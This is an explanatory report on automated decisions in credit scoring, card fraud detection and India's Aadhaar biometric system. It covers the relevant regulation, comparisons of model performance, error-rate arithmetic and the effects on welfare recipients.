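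In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court considered what the bureau has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, which of her personal data were used and how they led to the result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. It might be acceptable to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the bureau claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the bureau's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

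This ruling does not ban complex models, and using a simple one does not guarantee compliance. Even a scorecard's formula must be explained in plain language, though the explanation is short. For boosted trees, the bureau would have to rerun the model with changed data, because Shapley values do not show how different data would have changed the result. With an LLM, it would have to run the model several times on each version of the data.

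The EU AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits, but not detecting financial fraud. Developers will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision.

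The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply to credit scoring and benefits from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a scorecard fitted by regression.

### The American bank guidance of April 2026

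American bank supervisors have also revised their general guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance that dated from 2011. The new text is in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

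| Tool that decides on loans | April 2026 guidance | Where the reasons for a refusal come from |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule with no statistics behind it | outside | the rule |
| Points score fitted to past loans | inside | points lost on each answer |
| Boosted trees | inside | Shapley values or reruns with changed facts |
| LLM | outside | repeated tests of its outputs |

Some tools are hard to classify. A rule that refuses anyone with debts above 40% of income could count as a model if statisticians derived that threshold from past losses. It is also unclear whether a typed decision model counts as generative AI.

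For the models it covers, the guidance recommends testing on data from a later period, comparing predictions with what happened, and having independent experts challenge the design. When a model's theory is hard to examine, a bank can benchmark the model against others. A bank could do this by running a scorecard alongside its boosted trees, which would produce the comparison that Rudin wants organisations to report.

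The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies state that supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring it, although the agencies can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) calls this a deliberate break with the past, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

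In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists none through 2 December.

### What a bank has to decide for itself

Supervisors have meanwhile been paying attention to generative AI. By June they had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

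The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI. The framework mainly addresses generative AI and agents, and it covers credit decisions. OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure, how much control is handed over and how much human oversight there is, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework is not enforceable either and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged.

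A bank that wants an LLM to recommend loan decisions has to set its own standards. It must choose how many times to run each application through the model, how much disagreement between runs to accept, and whether a supplier's update calls for new tests. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion piece (2026), argues that examiners will still ask about testing and independent challenge, and that a bank should be able to name the person responsible for each AI agent.

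The duty to give reasons limits the bank's choices more than either document does. If an LLM only extracts figures from payslips and bank statements, and a scorecard makes the decision, the refusal letter can still cite the points the applicant lost, provided someone checks the figures. If the LLM makes the decision, the bank cannot safely copy the model's explanation into the letter. It has to test which facts change the decision, and it may find that the decision varies even when the facts stay the same.

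## Card fraud: models trained on billions of transactions

Complex models probably have a stronger case in fraud detection than in any other automated decision. A bank has a fraction of a second to decide whether to block a card payment, and it usually sends no letter afterwards, whereas it has to tell a rejected loan applicant why. Many banks and payment companies use boosted trees to detect fraud, and several have now trained foundation models on billions of payments. However, the companies have published much more about the fraud they catch than about the honest customers they block.

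### How fraud differs from reoffending

A reoffending score forecasts an outcome that chance events can still change, whereas a fraud score is about the present. When a payment request arrives, the person making it either is or isn't the cardholder, and the data may already contain clues to the answer. Rudin's argument that a simple model probably exists among the best ones relies on outcomes being noisy, so it is weaker for card fraud.

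Card fraud models also have far more data to learn from. In *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Emily Sands, head of data and AI at the payment company Stripe, says it handles about 50,000 payments a minute. That is about as many payments every five seconds as there were families in the Fragile Families Challenge.

Feedback on card fraud comes sooner than feedback on life outcomes. A cardholder has to notice a strange charge and tell the bank, which then files a dispute, and Sands says this can take days or months. Weaker signals arrive immediately, such as a reply from the cardholder's bank that the security code was wrong. But a blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so the company may not find out that the customer was honest.

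Fraudsters also adapt. Sands gives the example of an early type of model that counted a card's activity over the past seven days. A thief who works this out can wait until the eighth. Publishing a fraud rule therefore helps thieves too, unlike publishing a 200-euro limit so that a benefit claimant can check her own case. Because fraudsters adapt, companies have to update their models quickly. During one wave of attacks, Stripe cut the time to launch an upgraded model from a day or two to less than an hour.

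Finally, evidence of fraud often lies in a group of payments. In card testing, criminals make tiny payments with stolen card numbers to find out which cards still work. A single request for 30 cents looks harmless, but Sands describes an attack of 200 nearly identical requests, about 40 seconds apart, among hundreds of thousands of real purchases at a large retailer.

### Logistic regression against boosted trees

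Simple models perform clearly worse on this task. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (Ogunsusi, Mezue and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds the model flags. The precision-recall area averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.035 on these data.

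The last two columns of the table follow from the precision and recall that the team reports.

| Model | Precision-recall area | Frauds caught per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.41 | 730 | 4,650 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 746 | 3,650 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 717 | 1,670 |
| LightGBM | 0.69 | 837 | 2,300 |
| XGBoost | 0.70 | 827 | 2,060 |

XGBoost caught more frauds than logistic regression and raised fewer than half as many false alarms, so moving the regression's threshold would not have closed the gap. The merged table has 434 columns, and a scoring rule short enough for a person to read would probably have done even worse than the regression.

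Ogunsusi and colleagues split the payments at random instead of by date, which makes the task easier than predicting next month's fraud. They also trained the neural network on a reduced sample, so its low score is weak evidence against neural networks. Other work on the same data supports the main result. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis* found that boosted trees clearly outperformed linear models and TabNet, a neural network built for tables. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) reports 0.77 for LightGBM and 0.65 for XGBoost, so which of these two boosted-tree implementations performs better depends on the set-up.

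### How a payments foundation model works

Boosted trees work on columns that analysts must define first, such as the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours. A payments foundation model learns from the raw sequence of payments. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the app-based bank Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customers. The events include payments, transfers, trades and customers' movements around the app. The method has five steps.

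1. The software turns each event into tokens. A payment of 640 euros gets one token for its amount, which stands for a range of similar amounts. The type of shop gets one token, and the free-text description gets one for each piece of a word. Field names have tokens too, so an amount can't be confused with a balance.
2. It adds the time. If an event took place $t$ seconds before the customer's latest one, the software converts the gap to $8\ln(1+t/8)$. A minute becomes 17, a day 74 and a year 121, which keeps short gaps distinct without letting long ones swamp them.
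3. During training, the software hides some of the tokens, sometimes including whole events, and the network learns to fill them in. To guess the hidden amount of a customer's petrol purchase, it has to pick up what that customer usually spends. Nobody needs to label any payment as fraudulent at this stage.
4. The network condenses the customer's history into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list has 192 numbers in the smallest version of the model and 1,024 in the largest. Similar histories get similar lists.
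5. Analysts train a small classifier on past frauds to turn the embedding into a probability.

The classifier can be a logistic regression, like the one for the housing claim, with weights that anyone at the bank can print. But its inputs have no names, so an investigator learns nothing from seeing that the 57th number raised the score. For their main results, Ostroukhov and colleagues also retrained 2–4% of the network's weights on each task.

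Visa trains its model to predict the next payment instead. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *TREASURE*, explain that its network has more than 150 million merchants, far too many to compute a probability for each one at every step. During training, the software therefore compares the real next merchant $y$ with a random sample of others. It minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{h\cdot m_y}}{\sum_{i\in I}e^{h\cdot m_i}}$$

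where $h$ summarises the card's history, $m_i$ is the embedding of merchant $i$, and $I$ contains the real merchant and the sample. The result is small when the real merchant scores well above the others.

To do this, the model processes a payment history in one pass and returns a score. It doesn't need to write text, so it makes no random choice of words. Companies' labels can obscure this. *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) describes a network that was trained on tables of transactions and that Mastercard does not intend to use as a chatbot. To find out how predictable such a product is, an agency should ask what it outputs.

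Stripe has a second, slower version that writes explanations, but Sands says it can't yet keep up with live payments. Many of the explanations also have no correct answer to check against, so Stripe uses an LLM to judge whether each one fits the payment.

### What the companies measured

Stripe announced its model in 2025, and Sands gives the most useful figures for it. The results for Vulcan, a model that the Indian payment company Razorpay launched in August, come from Amazon (2026), whose cloud service Razorpay used. In *We trained a language model on spending*, Zamir describes an experiment at Sardine, which sells fraud detection software. All the companies in the table tested their own models.

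| Company | Result | Compared with | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Caught 97% of card testing on large businesses, up from 59% | Its earlier models | Reportedly no rise, but no figure |
| Visa | Scored 2.12 times as high on an in-house measure of abnormal payments | The system in use | Not disclosed |
| Revolut | Precision up 16.7%, recall up 64.7% | A model built for the task | Only relative precision |
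| Razorpay | Found 5 times as many fraudulent or disputed payments | Not described | No more alerts than before |
| Sardine | Caught 28% more fraud | Its own boosted trees | 1% of payments flagged in both cases |

The share of these attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%. The "64%" in its announcement is the relative increase in the detection rate, from 59% to 97%. The fintech publication WhiteSight reports that false declines did not rise, although Stripe's announcement does not mention them. The result covers only one kind of fraud against one group of customers. The Stack reports that Stripe's more detailed numbers suggest that performance elsewhere was about equal to that of the previous systems, or slightly worse.

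Better labels can also explain some of the gains from these models. Before Stripe used the foundation model to block anything, it had the model flag possible card testing, and human experts checked the results. Stripe then trained its older model on the checked labels, and Sands says the older model did "way better". A company can therefore use a complex model to improve the training data and keep a simpler one to make the decisions.

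Visa's 111% gain is harder to interpret because Yeh and colleagues do not disclose the measure or describe the existing system, so nobody outside Visa can convert the gain into frauds caught or customers blocked. They trained the model on payments up to August 2022 and tested it on payments from that November. Visa was still working towards full deployment when they wrote. A version trained only to detect abnormal behaviour scored 1.96, compared with 2.11 for the full model, so most of the gain did not depend on general-purpose training. Versions with older recurrent neural networks scored about 1.4.

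Recall can't exceed 100%, so Revolut's 64.7% increase in recall means that the earlier model caught at most 61% of the fraud. Whether customers faced more false alarms depends on the earlier model's precision, which Revolut doesn't disclose. If half of the earlier alarms were correct, the new model raised about 18% more false alarms, but if 70% were correct, it raised about 14% fewer.

If the number of alerts stayed the same while the number of correct ones rose fivefold, Razorpay's claim implies that at most a fifth of its old system's alerts were correct. That would be a poor starting point, and Razorpay does not describe the old system. NPCI, which runs UPI, is planning its own payments model.

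Stripe reports that models tailored to individual businesses catch at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives. According to TechInformed, Mastercard claimed in 2024, based on its own analysis, that a fraud product had cut false positives by more than 85%.

### Where boosted trees held their own

Sardine's experiment is the most informative because it tests the embeddings and the hand-made columns both separately and together. For a client whose payments were not used to train the network, boosted trees with 77 hand-made columns had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.26, while the embeddings alone scored 0.17. Adding the embeddings to the 77 columns raised the trees' score to 0.34, so the foundation model helped most as a source of extra information for the older method. The first version of this combination did worse than the trees alone, because the embeddings'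 hundreds of unnamed columns added noise as well as signal.

Zamir expects this benefit to shrink elsewhere. A bank that issues cards has few details about each payment but a long history for each card, and more than 90% of the customers in the test had at least 75 earlier payments. An online shop sees the device, the basket and the delivery address, but may never have seen the customer before. Stripe serves such shops and still reports a large gain, probably in part because it can follow a card across many of them. According to Sands, Stripe has already seen 92% of the cards that are new to a given business.

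In some cases, embeddings also did not improve Stripe's more mature models. The gain in lending was small. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that a transformer from the Brazilian bank Nubank predicted loan defaults with an AUC 1.25% higher than LightGBM's.

Revolut's foundation model was worse than the existing system at detecting money laundering. Its $F_{0.5}$, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision, was 47.1% lower. Money launderers pass funds through several accounts, and the existing system had columns describing links between customers. The foundation model processed each customer's history separately, so it could not detect those links however many payments it had learned from.

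Simple counts can capture some fraud patterns that span several accounts. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Rahil Sharma (2026) added facts such as the number of different senders to an account to a boosted-tree model. In a staged fraud involving several accounts, the model with these facts found every fraudulent payment, while the version without them missed about a quarter. However, the added facts did not improve how well the model ranked the full set of simulated payments by fraud risk.

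Sharma's first results were suspiciously good, with an average precision of 0.998, because of a quirk in the simulator. The change in the sender's balance matched the payment amount for 99% of fraudulent payments but only 21% of honest ones. Sharma removed the balance columns. A buyer who sees near-perfect results on simulated payments should suspect a similar shortcut.

### False alarms among 4.2 million payments a day

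Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, describe a European retail bank that checks about 4.2 million card payments a day with XGBoost. About 0.08% of the payments, or 3,360 a day, are fraudulent. The bank is a representative profile rather than a specific institution, but its figures are detailed enough to work through. With a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.83, a typical day looks like this:

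| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,789 | 1,139 | 3,928 |
| Let through | 571 | 4,195,501 | 4,196,072 |
| Total | 3,360 | 4,196,640 | 4,200,000 |

The system flags only 0.027% of honest payments, or about one in 3,700, but these false alarms add up to over 400,000 a year and make up more than a quarter of all its alarms. At UPI's volume in January 2026, the same rate would mean nearly 6 million wrongly flagged payments that month.

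For a base rate $\pi$, a recall $r$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If the false positive rate rose to 0.1%, the bank would wrongly flag about 4,200 payments a day, more than the total number of frauds. With the same recall, only 40% of its alarms would be right. At 1%, it would raise about 42,000 false alarms a day, and only 6% of alarms would be right. More than half of the alarms would be right only if the system flagged fewer than one in 1,500 legitimate payments.

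A detection rate is therefore not very informative on its own. In the comparison by Ogunsusi and colleagues, XGBoost caught 83% of frauds, the same share as at this bank, but it also flagged about 7.5% of honest payments. At that rate, this bank would have more than 310,000 false alarms a day.

Some systems set their threshold according to how many false alarms the operator can accept. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes one that uses LightGBM for the final decision because it is fast. The software recalculates the threshold from recent scores as payment patterns change, to keep false positives within a fixed limit. This keeps the workload steady but could let more fraud through during a large attack. Stripe instead lowers the score needed to block groups of payments that look like part of an attack.

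Staff must review whatever the system doesn't settle automatically. At five minutes each, the bank's 3,928 daily alarms would occupy about 41 people working eight-hour days. That workload makes an LLM reviewer attractive, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Sharma gave an LLM agent uncertain cases along with the classifier's score, the facts behind it and similar past cases. The agent decided 65.0% of them correctly, while applying a threshold to the classifier's score got 71.7% right. In most of the cases where the two disagreed, the agent replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, always with a coherent explanation. This was a small test on simulated payments, and a stronger LLM might do better, but a convincing explanation would still not be a reason to trust its decisions.

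### The 200-millisecond limit

The bank in the example allows 200 milliseconds to prepare the inputs, score the payment and produce any explanation. No person can review a payment in that time, so software has to make the first decision. Boosted trees are fast enough, and Mestre and colleagues estimate that calculating Shapley values adds less than 50 milliseconds. An LLM that took 10 milliseconds per token could write only 20 tokens in 200 milliseconds, or about one sentence.

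A foundation model can meet the limit if the company does most of the computation beforehand. Zamir suggests computing and storing customers' embeddings in advance, so that only a small classifier has to run during the payment. However, a stored embedding may leave out the latest events. Ostroukhov and colleagues tested a similar problem by removing events so recent that Revolut's systems might not have delivered them yet. Neither precision nor recall for fraud fell by more than 0.2%. Card testing would be a harder case, because the requests that reveal an attack may be only seconds old.

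Sardine had not yet put its model into live use. Zamir considers the lack of explanations a "show-stopper" for regulated businesses, since no one can say what the 192nd number in an embedding means. For boosted trees, Mestre and colleagues recommend telling customers who dispute a blocked payment what would have changed the decision, such as a smaller amount or a shop in their own country. These explanations take about 100 milliseconds, so the bank would produce them only for the few cases that need them.

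### Why a blocked payment is easier to put right

A customer whose bank wrongly blocks a payment can often confirm that it was hers and try again, or use another card, so she may lose only a few minutes. If an agency wrongly refuses someone housing benefit, she may fall behind on rent while she waits for an appeal. Missed fraud is also easier to correct, because the cardholder can dispute the charge. Someone still loses money, but the bank can refund the cardholder without understanding the model.

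When a fraud score is uncertain, a payment company can also ask the customer for more evidence instead of approving or blocking the payment. Stripe asks some customers for a second proof of identity, such as a code from their bank. Most honest customers complete this step and most thieves can't. Sands reports that fraud fell by 30% on average among American businesses using Stripe's checkout. A benefits agency could similarly ask for a recent payslip before it opens an investigation, though a claimant may need days to get one.

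A simple rule can work alongside a complex model's fraud score. If the security code is wrong and the score is fairly high, Stripe blocks the payment. If Stripe knows the customer well and the code was probably mistyped, it may let the payment through. Blocking every payment with a wrong code would be easier to explain but would stop many honest purchases.

Some blocks are harder to put right. A traveller with one card may be stranded, and someone with unusual spending habits may be blocked repeatedly. None of the companies in the table reports how false alarms are distributed among customers, so an average rate could hide a group that the system blocks far more often. Freezing an account is more serious, because the customer may lose access to wages and rent money at once. Banks freeze accounts when they suspect money laundering, and Revolut's foundation model was much worse at detecting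 it than the company's existing system.

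## Aadhaar: matching faces and fingerprints for over a billion people

India's identity system, Aadhaar, also relies on models that nobody can read as a whole. As with card fraud, the questions it settles already have an answer, since two fingerprints either come from the same finger or they don't. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, makes two kinds of comparison.

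Authentication, or one-to-one matching, checks a person against a single record. A woman collecting subsidised grain gives her Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a scanner, and UIDAI answers yes or no. It handles about 100 million authentications a day and is preparing for 250–300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

Deduplication, or one-to-many matching, is much harder than one-to-one matching. When someone enrols, UIDAI compares their ten fingerprints, two irises and face with those of everyone already in the database, so that nobody gets two Aadhaar numbers.

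### Templates, match scores and thresholds

A neural network first turns each image into a template, a fixed-length list of numbers like the embeddings in payment models. Training makes two images of the same finger produce similar lists. *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes UIDAI's new system, Bharat ABIS, which uses 192 numbers for each finger, 512 for the face and 512 for each iris, or 3,456 per person.

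To compare two templates, the software multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds up the results. With invented templates of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) score 0. The system then combines the scores for the different body parts:

$$S = \sum_m w_m\,(q_m \cdot g_m)$$

Here $q_m$ is the newcomer's template for body part $m$, $g_m$ is the stored one, and $w_m$ is a weight. The face has the largest weight and the three outer fingers of each hand have the smallest. If $S$ is above a threshold, a staff member reviews the pair as a possible duplicate. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones.

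Koner and colleagues tested the networks on both tasks. The threshold let one false match in 10,000 through in the one-to-one test and wrongly flagged 0.1% of new people in the one-to-many test.

| | True matches missed, one record | Duplicates missed, 20 million records |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.5% | 63.6% |
| One fingerprint | 3% | 60.3% |
| One iris | 3.2% | 85.5% |
| Ten fingerprints | | 1.3% |
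| Ten fingerprints and both irises | | 0.14% |
| All three | | 0.01% |

The face network is excellent at confirming that someone is who she claims to be, but by itself it would be nearly useless for finding her among 20 million other people.

### False matches among 1.4 billion records

Let $f$ be the false match rate, the chance that two different people score above the threshold. A search of $N$ records then produces $Nf$ false matches on average. The chance of at least one is

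$$1-(1-f)^N$$

a formula that the Centre for Internet and Society applied to UIDAI's early results. It treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. For 1.4 billion records it gives:

| False match rate per comparison | Average false matches per enrolment | New enrolments with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 140,000 | all |
| One in a billion | 1.4 | 75% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0014 | 0.14%, or one in 700 |

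Even with a false match rate of one in a billion per comparison, three out of four new applicants would wrongly match someone who already had an Aadhaar number. Koner and colleagues report that all ten fingerprints together can reach that rate while missing 3.75% of true matches. Fingerprints alone are therefore not enough for a country the size of India.

More people are wrongly flagged as duplicates as a database grows, so an error rate from a small database doesn't apply to a large one. When the database held 84 million people, UIDAI wrongly flagged 0.057% of newcomers, according to the Deccan Herald. This implies a false match rate of about seven in a trillion per comparison. At the same rate per comparison, a database of 1.4 billion would wrongly flag nearly 1% of newcomers.

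Nobody could write a short rule for matching fingerprints, because the same finger looks different when it is dry, cut or pressed harder. Engineers have designed some matching methods by hand, such as IrisCode for irises, but these reduce an image to a code that a caseworker can't check by eye. An opaque network is justified here because no readable model comes close to the accuracy required.

The network's opacity also does less harm here than it would in a benefits decision. If the network wrongly flags a new applicant as a duplicate, an official can compare the two photographs and addresses without knowing how the network reached its score.

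An agency can also measure the network's errors and fix its threshold in advance. *BioBind* (2026), which describes another deduplication system, chooses the threshold on half of its test identities and measures errors on the other half. It stresses that the result depends on accuracy at the intended database size. If UIDAI keeps the weights and threshold fixed, comparing the same two templates will give the same result, apart from rare ties caused by rounding. But each new scan of a finger produces a slightly different template, so a person can fail once and pass a minute later.

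### The platform announced in February 2026

The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *The Invisible Shield* (2026) announced a new UIDAI platform on 20 February. Working with a research institute in Hyderabad, UIDAI had developed its own networks for fingerprints, faces and irises. It had already finished the improved deduplication for several states and expected to cover the country within months.

The platform also reads the documents people submit when they enrol and checks the details through DigiLocker, the government's online document store. A model that reads documents is less risky when a fixed comparison follows it, because a misread date of birth will usually fail to match the issuer's record. However, correctly read details can also fail to match. *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026) found that spellings and birth dates often differ between Indian databases because of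 old typing errors, and that poor households spend a lot of time and money correcting these errors.

The announcement gives no error rates for either part of the platform. The most detailed figures come from Koner and colleagues, most of whom work for UIDAI. They tested a deduplication system that appears to be Bharat ABIS, searching 20 million records for matches to 37,835 known duplicates and 34,812 people known to be new. The system missed 18 duplicates (0.05%) and wrongly flagged 35 new people (0.1%). These error rates were comparable to or better than those of the three commercial systems UIDAI uses.

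Matching missed more duplicates as the database grew. To keep the share of new people wrongly flagged at 0.1%, the team had to keep raising the score needed for a match, and more duplicates fell below that score.

| Records searched | 1 million | 20 million | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million | 220 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates missed | 0.15% | 0.28% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3% | 4% |

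(The paper's figures for 20 million records are inconsistent. At the same false alarm rate it gives 0.28%, 0.05% and 0.01% in different places.)

With 220 million records, raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. At UIDAI's target of a million deduplications a day, staff would have to review about 5,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Choosing a threshold therefore partly means deciding how many reviewers to employ.

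The full database has 1.55 billion records, seven times as many as in the largest test, partly because UIDAI doesn't delete the records of people who have died. In May, Koner and colleagues wrote that scaling up to the full database would require "significant innovations in model design, training and engineering". That is hard to reconcile with the government's February forecast of a national rollout within months. The tests also searched only for adults, although the system has to handle everyone over five.

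Independent evidence of Aadhaar's accuracy is scarce. UIDAI told the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that deduplication was 99.9% accurate, though slightly less so for people with poor biometrics. The auditor's report, *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, notes that UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019. That is only about 0.04% of the numbers issued, but it excludes undetected duplicates. UIDAI replied that an automated process looks for these and that new contracts set stricter limits for suppliers, but it did not tell the auditors how many duplicates the process had caught.

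Banerjee (2026) adds in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* that no outside body has had access to the live database to audit its accuracy. He notes that India's Supreme Court relied heavily on the claim that Aadhaar prevents duplicates when it upheld the system in 2018. UIDAI could let auditors run known duplicates through the live system under supervision, without anyone's fingerprints leaving its servers. Until it does, the case for its networks rests on UIDAI's own tests on a seventh of the database.

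### Voice agents that phone residents

UIDAI uses generative AI to talk with residents, a separate job from matching. In March 2025 it signed an agreement with the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI for voice agents that ask residents how an enrolment or update went and whether anyone overcharged them. The agents also warn people about suspicious authentication attempts. They started with ten languages, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI partners with indigenous GenAI Company Sarvam AI to enhance user experience* (2025). The models run on UIDAI's own premises with no connection to outside networks, so Sarvam can't change them remotely.

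Sarvam AI's *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians* gives the number of residents served as 40 million (four crore) but gives no error rates. Error rates matter little for feedback calls, because if an agent mishears a complaint about an overcharge, UIDAI loses one report among millions and the resident keeps her Aadhaar number. An agent can also phrase the same question differently from one call to the next without treating anyone unfairly. But a resident whose enrolment is wrongly rejected by the matching system may be unable to use any of the more than 250 welfare schemes that require Aadhaar.

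Mistakes in fraud alerts are more serious. UIDAI can phone a resident to ask whether she made an authentication attempt, and if the agent misunderstands her answer, a thief may get through. If she answered by pressing 1 or 2 and a fixed rule acted on her reply, most of that risk would be removed, and the agent could still explain the question in her language.

Sarvam also lists age checks for people over 70 and the life certificates that pensioners submit to prove they are alive. On its page, Sarvam describes the agents as both giving information about these certificates and letting pensioners submit them by voice. An agent that only explains the procedure can do limited harm, but one that wrongly records a failed submission could interrupt a pension. UIDAI should measure the error rate for voice submissions separately.

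### Deepfakes and fake fingers

Generative AI also helps attackers, who could use a deepfake, a synthetic image, video or voice that imitates a real person, to pass a remote identity check. In Business Today's *'AI has industrialised deception'* (2026), UIDAI's head of engineering, Barada Prasad Sabut, says that fake faces, voices and fingerprints have improved quickly. UIDAI responds with liveness detection, which uses networks to judge whether an image comes from a living person. It now checks every fingerprint submitted for authentication this way. The Aadhaar app launched in January 2026 also has liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification* (2026).

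Koner and colleagues report that the fingerprint and face detectors each catch 99.5% of fakes and wrongly reject 0.5% of real people. Suppose that one in 10,000 of 100 million daily attempts is fake. Detectors with these error rates would stop 9,950 of the 10,000 fakes but also turn away about 500,000 genuine people, who would make up 98% of everyone rejected. (The fingerprint figure comes from enrolment scanners, so the rate in ration shops may be different.)

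The face detector's test covered printed photographs, photographs with holes cut for real eyes, bent photographs and replayed video. It did not cover deepfakes fed directly into an app, bypassing the camera, so the 99.5% figure is little evidence of how well the detector would catch them. Attackers also adapt, as card thieves do, so UIDAI will have to keep retraining its detectors, and last year's error rate may not hold this year.

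Some defences are simple. The capture device encrypts the image immediately, which makes it hard to swap in even a realistic fake later. At an enrolment centre, an attendant can also notice someone holding up a photograph. These measures work for remote checks only if the device itself is secure, so pressure for more complex detectors will probably continue as more people authenticate by phone. Sabut acknowledges that some groups still can't fully use face authentication, and stricter liveness checks could exclude more of them.

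### The Jharkhand experiment

The best evidence on how biometric checks affect welfare recipients comes from the state of Jharkhand, which began to require fingerprint authentication for subsidised food in 2016. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on the change, covering about 15 million beneficiaries. The experiment randomised which areas introduced the requirement first, so differences between early and late areas could be attributed to the requirement.

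Authentication alone did not reduce leakage, the grain that goes missing before it reaches the people entitled to it. It made collecting food slightly more costly for the average beneficiary. People who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received 10% less.

The state then used the authenticated sales records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have, and delivered less to dealers who appeared to have stock left over. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount of food people received. This second stage was not randomised, so the evidence for its effects is weaker. Across all the reforms, 1.5–2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

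Drèze et al. call the economists' summary of these results misleading. They describe the reform as "pain without gain" and argue that the reconciliation of dealers' stocks ended too soon to change this. Muralidharan and his co-authors defend their reading. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a short-lived fall in corruption should count, since the experiment found no such fall from authentication alone.

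A more accurate fingerprint network would not have prevented much of this harm. No network can recognise someone whose Aadhaar number is not linked to their ration card, so the 10% loss came from the simple rule of refusing food without a match. Officials also cancelled ration cards they believed belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries, but a related survey by the same economists found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire.

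Authentication can't stop every kind of theft either. Banerjee notes that a dealer can verify a customer's fingerprint and then hand over less grain than the record shows.

### Failed fingerprints and ways around them

UIDAI told the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that 74–76% of fingerprint authentications succeeded in 2019–20, up from 70–72% three years earlier. It added that people who fail at first may succeed on a later attempt. The auditors received no data behind these success rates. They also cited government estimates for 2016–17, in which failure rates ranged from 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh to 49% in Jharkhand. UIDAI said it had not analysed the differences between states because authentication requests don't include a location.

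Repeated attempts help less when the same people keep failing. If everyone failed 25% of the time, and each attempt was independent, 1.6% of people would fail three times in a row ($0.25^3$). Suppose instead that one person in ten has badly worn fingers and fails 90% of the time, while the rest fail 18% of the time. The average failure rate is still about 25%, but about 8% of people fail three times in a row, and nearly all of them have worn fingers. The average doesn't reveal this group, which in practice includes many manual labourers and elderly people.

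Koner and colleagues report that adding UIDAI's own fingerprint network to a supplier's software roughly halved authentication failures, with the largest gains among elderly people and manual labourers. They don't give the failure rate before or after. If the "millions" of extra successes among 50 million daily authentications means at least 2 million, then about as many were still failing, which is at least 4%.

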